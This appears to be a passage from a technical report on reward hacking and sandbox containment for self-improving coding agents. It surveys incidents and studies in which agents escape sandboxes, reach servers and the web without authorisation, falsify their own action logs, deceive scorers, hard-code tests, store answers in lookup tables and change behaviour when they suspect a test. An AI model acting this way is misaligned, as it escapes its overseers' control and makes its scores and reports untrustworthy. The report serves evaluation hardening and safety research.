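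Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as specified. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. Most agents had already obtained the right string by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

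Node 114 got a perfect score without leaving its sandbox. The OpenAI agents broke out of theirs but gained nothing from it. Operators therefore cannot assume that a score is honest because the sandbox is secure, or that the sandbox held because the score is ordinary.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful but small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An agent that can change its own log can mislead investigators as well as the scorer, which is another reason to record its actions from outside its sandbox.

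These figures are somewhat uncertain. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that one of these agents had taken part in the hack. The investigators don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm this. OpenAI's own account also describes the unauthorised messages and the break-in, so these basic facts don't rest on the investigators' report alone.

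Monitoring failed along with containment. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know the extent of the agents' communication. Staff fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests, and the agents were communicating again within days. On July 19, eight days after agents had entered Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that exposed the affair.

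The agents did not rewrite their own code, so they were not self-improving, but reinforcement learning had changed their underlying models in a comparable way. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files, inspect evaluation code and probe the limits of tools had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. Rogero is more definite, listing the episode as an example of training that strengthened a habit of looking for exploits. The increase during training supports that view, but neither source reports a comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

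#### Web access from an offline sandbox

Prime Intellect, a company that makes tools for training and testing models, found a smaller failure while preparing another experiment. Its *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* (August 2026) describes a test in which agents had to recover a code word from a software project. The researchers had removed the word from the project and its history and turned off web access, so they expected every model to fail. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro reached the web and submitted the correct word.

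The agent was not self-improving, and the company found no sign that it had accessed anything except public material. Its instructions were to use the "capabilities available in the task environment", which may not have made clear that the web was off limits. The score was equally misleading either way. One success is also little evidence of how often models do this, and Prime Intellect doesn't give a rate. But the weakness affected common evaluation setups, and the makers of two widely used testing tools have since released fixes.

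The test was an easy way to check a sandbox for leaks. The sandbox did not contain the answer, so a correct answer had to come from a guess or a leak, whereas on an ordinary task it could also come from skill.

There is less evidence about self-improving agents. Zhang and colleagues report no sandbox escapes by the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is reassuring, but it covers only one system running a 2024 model. The later cases involve much stronger models, which someone could put inside the same agent code today.

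### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now contains its most capable ("frontier") models. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) covers the arrangements in detail.

OpenAI now trains these models without a live internet connection, inside three nested boundaries. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these boundaries. The company also monitors everything its frontier models generate. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job.

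OpenAI's central Control Room system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into their program. If Control Room goes down, the frontier models' output stops too. The delay occurs because the servers store each permission briefly before rechecking it, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

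The same approach would suit a self-improving agent. Whatever the agent has done to its own code, it can't choose another action without a reply from the model. Commands it has already started may keep running, though, so the operator would need to shut down the sandbox as well.

On September 20, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot even though its environment was supposed to prevent this. Monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours, which showed the need for a faster way to stop it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

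The company had already announced a stricter rule. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a policy to halt any flagged process that staff cannot clear within 30 minutes. Either the policy was not yet in force on September 20 or the company failed to carry it out. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which supports the second explanation.

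The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, while the two and a half hours also include any time people took to decide. A fast switch cannot shorten that decision, so the automatic stop may be the more valuable change. Both changes are recent, and OpenAI's description of them is not evidence of how they perform in a real emergency.

### What strict isolation costs

The most visible drawback of containment is paused training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Concern about a forthcoming model's hacking abilities contributed to both delays, so containment does not account for all of the lost time. Monitoring also uses computing power that could otherwise go to research,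 and eWeek calls this overhead substantial.

Isolation also changes what an agent can learn. Programmers look things up, install packages and read other people's code. An agent that improves itself without being able to do these things may become good at working without them, and some of its changes to itself may be useless in ordinary programming work. Operators can copy packages and documents into the sandbox, but somebody has to choose them and keep them up to date.

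Strict isolation cannot last if the agent is to do useful work. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model in their jobs, it leaves the research sandbox and gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and then relies more on monitoring and on the model's own behaviour. The problem did not arise with the Darwin Gödel Machine because nobody used its agents for practical work. A company that wants to use such an agent has to decide when to relax the sandbox, and a high benchmark score is a poor reason to do so if the agent might have got it by tampering.

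For a small experiment on public code, most of the protection comes from time limits, disposable environments and keys with limited permissions, which an engineer can set up in a few days at most. It takes more work to give an agent some access to the outside world while controlling what it does there.

### Can containment keep up?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months the agents will be much more capable. If they try as hard to beat the scorer as the agents did in July, they will look hard for the remaining holes. She argues that developers need models that are not motivated to cheat, and enforced common standards.

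OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example that supports her. The company asked several models to improve a small training program and post the results on its internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models gave up on posting publicly when the sandbox blocked them. A newer model, built to work for long periods, spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and posted its results. The sandbox had seemed adequate partly because the earlier models stopped trying.

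Rogero similarly concludes that preventing every form of cheating is usually infeasible, particularly when models attack the sandbox itself. An agent needs to find only one hole that the defenders missed. When hundreds of agents share what they find, as they did in July, all of them can use a hole that one agent discovers.

But defenders benefit from stronger models too. OpenAI uses its own best models as test attackers, so it can close the holes they find before other agents use them. Fixes also spread, as they did when Prime Intellect warned other evaluation groups before publishing. And a sandbox with one carefully checked connection gives even a very capable agent far less to exploit than a sandbox with twenty connections. Cotra's argument is most convincing against relying on containment alone. OpenAI seems to accept this much, since its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes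 containment one of four parts of its plan, alongside monitoring, alignment and incident response.

A self-improving agent changes during the run, so a sandbox that contained the first version may not contain the fiftieth, which could have better tools and be more persistent. If escaping raises the score, for instance by giving access to published solutions, selection will favour the versions that escape. Operators should therefore test the sandbox at the start, repeat the test with the strongest versions in the archive, and test again whenever they change the model.

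Changing the model may affect safety the most. Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety of their experiments partly to sandboxing and partly to "the current limitations" of the models available at the time. Anyone who runs their code with a model from late 2026 will be putting a much more capable agent in the same sandbox.

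## Attacking the tests before relying on them

Locking the evaluator and sandboxing the agent don't make weak tests stronger. An agent can still pass a weak test with the function that always returns 9, even without access to the scoring code or the internet. Operators should therefore try to fool the evaluator themselves before a run starts.

Attacks on a benchmark's tests are likely to succeed on some tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an attack on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work through a command line. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were told to pass each task's checks without doing the work, and they could not see the checking code. A judge model read the 4,848 attempts that passed and classified 75% as hacks. These hacks covered 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. The researchers checked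 the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms, but with a sample that small the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports the same number of exploits on the same 1,860 tasks, from over 40,000 trials, but counts 331 hackable environments, or 18%. Both figures measure what a determined attacker can do, not how often ordinary agents cheat. Hacking could still raise a score substantially. If an agent that honestly solves 40% of tasks also learned to hack the vulnerable 22%, its score would rise to about 53%, assuming the vulnerable tasks are no easier than the rest.

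Some flaws are common enough to look for directly. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents into eight recurring patterns and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. A checklist helps with known mistakes, but finding new ones requires submitting bad work and seeing how the evaluator handles it.

### Submitting work that is known to be wrong

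The easiest attack is to run an agent that returns each project unchanged. If it scores above zero, either some tests accept the original, broken code or the scoring counts missing evidence as success. A score of zero rules out only the most basic faults.

A similar attack would have exposed the weakness behind node 114. If Zhang and colleagues had given their scorer a log with an invented tool call but no markers, the scorer would not have flagged it. They could have discovered this in minutes, before running 150 iterations.

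Operators should next submit plausible but wrong solutions, such as a program that handles only the examples in the task description. Each one the evaluator accepts points to a missing test. They should also submit solutions they know to be correct, since an evaluator that rejects correct work rewards agents for matching its errors.

Xiaomi did both at scale when it prepared coding tasks for two language models. Its report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), covers reinforcement learning, which changes the model rather than the agent code, but the reward plays the same role as a proxy score. Where a task came with a reference fix, the tests for the requested change had to fail before the fix and pass after it, and tests of existing behaviour had to pass both times. Xiaomi required the same results in eight reruns to exclude tests that sometimes fail at random. This catches very unreliable tests, but one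 that fails 10% of the time still has a 43% chance of getting through.

These checks show that the tests distinguish the original code from the reference fix, but not that they reject a bad fix. Xiaomi therefore had a coding agent attempt each task four times, and gave the attempts to an auditing agent along with the tests and their results. The auditor first worked out what a correct solution required, then judged each attempt. If a solution passed the tests but looked wrong to the auditor, this suggested that the tests were too weak. If it failed but looked right, this suggested that the tests were too strict or had not run properly. The auditor is a language model and can also be wrong, so Xiaomi used these disagreements to choose which tasks to review.

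EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a more controlled version of the same comparison. EleutherAI, a research group, built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and there is one secure checker for comparison. A program that passes the flawed checker and fails the secure one has gained something it did not earn:

unearned reward = reward from flawed checker − reward from secure checker

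A gap does not always mean that the model used the planted exploit. In one training run, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the task that contained bugs the flawed checker's tests missed. An operator would want to repair the checker in either case.

EleutherAI's results also show why the attacker needs explicit instructions to cheat. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 of 26 exploit types and tested them on the rest. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. Testing an evaluator by watching Qwen do ordinary work would have missed most of the exploits Qwen could find.

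### Looking for leaked answers

Even perfect tests give a false score if the agent can look up the answer. In Xiaomi's training, agents working on repair tasks repeatedly obtained a published fix and based their own on it. Their fixes passed the tests because they were correct, but the agents had not worked them out from the bug reports.

Preparing a project with the fix already applied can leave traces of the fix behind, so before training, Xiaomi deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and any caches that might contain the solution. It also removed the project's history after the point where the task begins, blocked network access to later versions, and told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions.

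A search of this kind finds leaks only where somebody thought to look, so finding none is weak evidence that none exist. A stronger check is to remove everything an agent would need to work out the answer and see whether it still gets the answer right, as Prime Intellect did with its missing code word. Even then, a wrong answer may only mean that this agent did not look hard enough for a leak.

### Changing the inputs

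Operators can also change the details of a task without changing the task itself. If the test for the largest number uses the list 3, 8, 5 instead of 4, 9, 2, the function that always returns 9 fails. A stored answer will usually fail after such a change, while a real solution will usually still pass. The new version may be harder or contain a mistake, so the operator should run a trusted solution on it before blaming the agent for a lower score.

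Passing the new version of the tests shows only that the solution does not depend on the details that changed. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list might start from zero and replace it with each larger number it finds. It will pass every test if all the test lists contain positive numbers, but it will wrongly return zero for a list of only negative numbers. The variations have to include different kinds of input as well as different values.

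Details outside the task's data can also reveal an answer. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent can infer the answer from nearby metadata (information about the files rather than their contents). Operators should vary or remove such details.

### Planting a shortcut that leaves a trace

The attacks so far test the evaluator. Developers can also test the agent with a planted shortcut, which means giving it a detectable way to cheat and recording whether it does.

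*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The folder contained the reference solution and the hidden tests, as if left there by accident. Monitoring software recorded each time an agent opened or changed these files, so no person or model had to read the agent's log to decide whether it cheated.

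A record of an agent opening the files is almost certainly accurate, but an agent with an empty record may still have cheated without touching the folder. Roth and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking.

Opening the files is not always clearly cheating, however. The paper says that a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note as printed only explains what the files are for. Without a further instruction, an agent that read them broke no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 used the tests to match the required behaviour exactly, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. Its score would still have been useless as a measure of skill, but an agent that discloses its use of the tests is much less worrying than one that conceals it.

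Thaman's benchmark uses shortcuts that could arise naturally in longer tasks, such as skipping a verification step or changing a function that the evaluation uses. Exploit rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for one of DeepSeek's R1 models. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, took the shortcuts substantially more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3. Making the environments harder to exploit reduced the rates.

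### Setting tasks with no honest solution

If nobody can solve a task honestly, any success is suspicious. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by using tests that contradict the task description. For example, the description might ask for the largest number in a list while the test expects the smallest. An agent can then pass only by ignoring the description and writing code for the test. The honest response is to follow the description and fail, or to report the contradiction.

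Roth and colleagues ran four newer models on 100 of these tasks each, and the models passed 78% to 100% of them by hard-coding the contradictory results. This may partly reflect a reasonable habit. Programmers often treat the tests as the more precise statement of what a client wants, and a model that does the same is not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. The result is strong evidence that these models will follow a wrong test, which matters when an evaluator contains mistakes, but weaker evidence that they would steal an answer.

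The comparison with the planted folder supports this distinction. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden files most often but hacked least often on ImpossibleBench. On EvilGenie, another benchmark of reward hacking, each of the four cheated at most 2% of the time. An operator who used just one of these tests would measure the rate of one kind of cheating and could not assume that it applied to the others.

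Impossible tasks must not count toward the score that decides which agent versions to keep. Honest versions score nothing on them, so counting them would directly favour versions that cheat. Tasks can also be impossible by accident, as many ExploitGym tasks apparently were in July 2026. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks, so an operator should look closely at any task that no version has solved honestly.

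### Repairing the tests and attacking again

Repairing a test may leave other holes open, and it can make the test so strict that it rejects correct solutions. The operator therefore has to repeat the earlier attacks after each round of repairs and check again that correct solutions pass.

Xiaomi needed several rounds of this when preparing *MiMo-V2.6*. After the cleanup, a dedicated "hack agent" searched the environments for remaining leaks and weaknesses, starting with examples from earlier experiments and also looking for new routes. It found many routes that had not appeared during training and that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi closed them and ran the agent again, which exposed further weaknesses. Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment.

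This is a sensible place to stop attacking and start the run, but the environments may still have holes. An attacker that finds a particular hole on one try in twenty has a 60% chance of missing it in ten tries. The models being trained make about 25,000 attempts at each step and become more capable as training goes on.

Xiaomi therefore kept auditing attempts during training and used what it found to improve the environments. On many coding tasks, a grading model also examined the attempts and set the reward to zero when it found clear evidence that an agent had relied on a leaked or outside answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the run for both models.

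That is a good result for training on this scale, but its cause is unclear. The company had also trained the models on corrected examples of earlier cheating, and it reports no full run with the safeguards removed. The figure covers only hacks the audit confirmed. In separate experiments, models trained without the grading model increasingly used other workarounds to pass the tests, such as suppressing errors, relaxing checks and changing settings to suit the evaluation. These workarounds do not require a leaked answer, so an audit that looked only for leaks would miss them.

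The records of all these attacks need protection too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat on a different problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

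Vaid studied agents that share a record of their work, not agents that edit their own code. But a self-improving agent often learns from logs of earlier versions, and a log that describes a failed exploit could teach it the exploit. Labelling an exploit as forbidden is not enough, so operators should store the attack results where neither the agent nor the model that proposes its edits can read them.

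### Does telling the agent not to cheat work?

Telling an agent not to reward hack takes much less work than repairing an evaluator, but in June 2025 it seemed to do little. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* reported reward hacking rates between 70% and 95% across several prompts.

Newer models respond better. Roth and colleagues tested five of them with no instruction about cheating and with four increasingly specific ones. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened or changed the planted files:

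| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

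For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved the rate and a specific one almost eliminated the behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate did not fall much until the instruction mentioned the files. It rose from 47.7% to 59.8% after the general warning, but this could be chance because each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs.

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because an operator who knew about a specific hole would close it rather than ask agents to avoid it. On that basis, a warning is worth including, but the reward hacking rate in these models is still at least 12% with one.

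The agents' written reasoning shows how an instruction can fail even when the model takes it into account. After the general warning, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution was an exploit and decided it was legitimate problem-solving. Claude Opus 5, warned about a leak, consulted the solution's method, reasoning that this differed from taking the answer. GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder, noted that it had already run the files and that the rule did not mention running them.

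*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more models. The security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Without an instruction not to cheat, models cheated in 37.1% of their passes, so the average score fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when only honest solutions counted. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

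Eight models still cheated successfully under that prompt, and four cheated more than before. With one attempt per task, a single extra case raises a model's rate by about four points, so some of those increases may be noise. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure as the prompts grew stricter. Banning one route may therefore push an agent to another that is harder to monitor.

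Self-improving agents can usually edit their own prompts, so a later version could shorten or delete the instruction while tidying its prompt. Selection would favour that edit if it raised the score. The instruction should therefore come from a layer that the agent cannot change. Even then, the agent may not follow it, as node 114 showed.

### Current cheating rates

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most did not admit it when asked.

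The newest models do much better on an independent test published in December. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further figures from it:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
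| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The clearest sign of progress is the difference between Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, well below Opus 5's 14.1%. The ranges are too wide to separate models with similar rates.

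Gray Swan defines reward hacking more broadly than a self-improving system's operator might. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The company pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low rate of hacking per attempt can still produce many hacks over a whole run. At a rate of 0.8%, a run with 4,800 attempts would contain about 38 hacks. This is only a rough illustration, because the rate on real coding tasks may be much lower or higher than in scenarios designed to tempt an agent. Even a single hack can matter if later versions inherit it.

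### When a model recognises the trap

Planted shortcuts reveal only the kinds of cheating that somebody anticipated, and they are becoming easier for models to recognise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a planted-shortcut task, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

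On a wider set of planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary benchmark task with an accidental flaw in its scoring, the model exploited the flaw. peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding obvious traps. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the evidence on accidental flaws includes only one such task. If the impression is right, a low cheating rate on planted shortcuts is weak evidence that a model will leave accidental flaws alone.

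Other evidence suggests that models now often suspect they are being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to showing whether a model acts on that suspicion. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

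Operators can measure the effect on their own agents with peralice's method, running the same task with and without a line saying that it is a test and comparing how often the agent cheats. A large gap would mean that the planted shortcuts make the agent look more honest than it is. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test without being told.

When an attack on the tests uncovers an accidental flaw, the operator can fix it in the real evaluator and keep the flawed version among ordinary tasks as a monitored trap. Such a flaw makes a better trap than an obvious folder of answers. EleutherAI plans to study using easily hackable problems in a similar way, to give early warning that a model has started to cheat.

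If the system discards every agent version that exploits a trap, it keeps the honest versions but also the ones that recognise the trap and avoid it. Operators therefore need to replace the traps during a run and include some traps whose results never affect selection.

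## Checking whether the gains are real

Tests that survive every planned attack can still overstate an agent's progress. Over a long run, the agent may find a weakness that the attacks missed, or it may improve only on the tasks in its benchmark. Operators can check for both by testing the result on something that had no influence on the run.

### The held-out gap

Suppose that a system selects programs by their results on one set of tests, and that the operator keeps a second set out of the run entirely. Researchers usually call the first set visible, although in some systems the agent sees only its scores. The held-out gap is

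gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

*SpecBench*, a benchmark from Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², contains an extreme example. One of its tasks is to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. During one search, an agent wrote a real 7,900-line compiler. A later version ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers.

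| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The search ranked versions by their visible score, so it chose the lookup table. Ranking them by held-out score would have reversed that choice. An operator who uses held-out tests to choose a winner needs a third set of tests to measure how good the winner is, because the held-out tests were already used to select it.

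The gap between the visible and held-out scores is only informative alongside the held-out score itself, because a compiler that fails every test also has a gap of zero. Some agents produced such a compiler on this task. For a self-improving agent, comparing the first version with the last also helps. If the visible score has risen by 30 points and the held-out score by 10, at most a third of the apparent progress has carried over.

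### How often visible gains fail to carry over

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured reward hacking on two kinds of programming task in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. For 100 steps, their agents repeatedly edited a program, saw a public score and built on promising versions. The researchers then measured each result with a private test. Despite the title, the agents edited other programs, not their own code, but they faced the same pressure to raise a score as self-improving agents.

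The first kind of task came from a benchmark called KernelBench. The agent received a working kernel, a small program that carries out one calculation on a graphics chip, and had to make it faster. Its public score was the new kernel's speed relative to the original when run alone. For the private score, the researchers put the kernel into a program that trains a whole model and measured how fast the training ran. They counted the result as a hack if the kernel was faster on its own but the training was no faster or failed.

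A kernel can run faster when tested alone by leaving out something that training needs. For example, it may disable the step that works out how each calculation contributed to the model's errors. Training uses this step to adjust the model, so the model can't learn through that kernel. Other kernels work only for the input sizes in the public test.

The rule may also count some kernels as hacks even though they do what the user asked. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, and a small timing error could hide that gain.

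The other tasks came from ALE-Bench, a collection of contest problems about scheduling, packing and similar puzzles. Their public score used a small set of test cases and their private score used the full set, so a program counted as a hack if it had improved only on the cases in the public score.

By these rules, Zhao and colleagues counted 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench as hacks. No model had the lowest rate on both benchmarks. Without any countermeasure, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench (70.5%) but the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%), and the reverse was true of Claude Opus 4.5 (84.0% and 33.3%). The ALE-Bench rates are rough because they come from only ten problems.

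The gap between public and real gains widened in longer runs. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. One would expect this if agents relied more on exploits as real improvements ran out. An operator who measures the held-out score only at the end won't see when the gap widened and may discard a better early version.

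### Asking the agent to check itself

Zhao and colleagues also tested a cheap remedy, which they call retrospection. From time to time, the system showed the model the history of the search, including the code changes and their scores, and asked whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the model thought so, its criticism went into the later prompts. The score itself did not change. The table shows hacking rates averaged over the three models:

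| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the settings cut hacking on KernelBench by 17 and 19 points. Part of the improvement may be luck, because it is hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps should help so much when reviewing 10% or 20% does nothing. The setting that worked best on KernelBench also had the highest hacking rate on ALE-Bench. An operator could not have known in advance which setting to use, and would have needed private tests to check whether it worked.

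Self-critique probably has a limited effect on reward hacking because the search still keeps whatever scores best. A model may identify an exploit and stop proposing it, but the versions that already contain it remain at the top of the ranking. The hacking rate fell in AIDE², which used private scores to choose which rewrites to keep, but nobody knows whether the private scores caused the drop.

### Larger programs and stronger models

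*SpecBench*, which the same researchers published in May 2026, covers 30 tasks larger than kernels and contest solutions. They range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests mostly combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test checks all three in one query. The reference solution for each task passes both sets, so a gap of zero between the two scores is possible.

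The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores differed widely. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores (exceeded by only a tenth of runs) rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Some short programs have parts that interact in complicated ways, and some long ones divide into independent pieces.

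Models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. This difference between models barely showed in the visible scores, so a company that switched to a cheaper model could get much worse programs without seeing any change in its test results.

More searching did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, because the agent now had a reason to make the features work together. But the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Better tests seem to help when an agent could already do the work but had no feedback on it.

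### When a gap is not a hack

*SpecBench* calls its measure the "reward hacking gap", but an agent can produce a gap without exploiting anything. In one run, an agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had written separate code for each kind of command, and the pieces did not share the information needed to answer a combined query. A human programmer short of time might have delivered the same thing. The researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking. In a selection of programs they inspected, failures of this kind were common and deliberate exploits were rare.

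The clearest case is a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside the SpecBench benchmark. Its developers had tested it against a standard collection of more than 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of this 14.5-point gap came from tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The compiler passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined features.

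Nobody had optimised this compiler for SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap cannot be the result of exploiting them. The gap shows that the visible and held-out tests measure partly different things. The compiler's developers had tested valid programs thoroughly but had no tests for invalid ones. The held-out tests were useful because they found a real fault in the compiler, but calling it "reward hacking" is misleading.

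*SpecBench* concludes that less capable models tend to reward hack more. A simpler explanation, though, is that they are worse at designing large programs, so they finish the separate features but fail to connect them. In the programs inspected, weaker models produced more disconnected features and fewer complete solutions, which supports this explanation.

The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust a score, since the database's perfect visible score was misleading whatever the agent was trying to do. But the cause does affect the remedy, because an incomplete program may be worth finishing, while the lookup table must be discarded, along with any later version that inherits it.

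Comparing the scores of different versions can help distinguish real progress from reward hacking. If an edit raises the visible score a lot and the held-out score a little, the agent has probably made real but incomplete progress. If the visible score rises while the held-out score falls, the edit has replaced a working solution with something else. Between the two compilers, the visible score rose from 53% to 97% while the held-out score fell from 43% to zero. An honest rewrite can also break things, so there is no exact cutoff, but a fall that large is a good reason to read the code.

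### Held-out tests or a model judge?

A language model can also check for reward hacking by reading the finished program. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared this method with held-out tests and found that the language model judged well and the tests added little. They gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and put the visible tests in a folder the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they randomly held out 30% of the test cases, up to ten.

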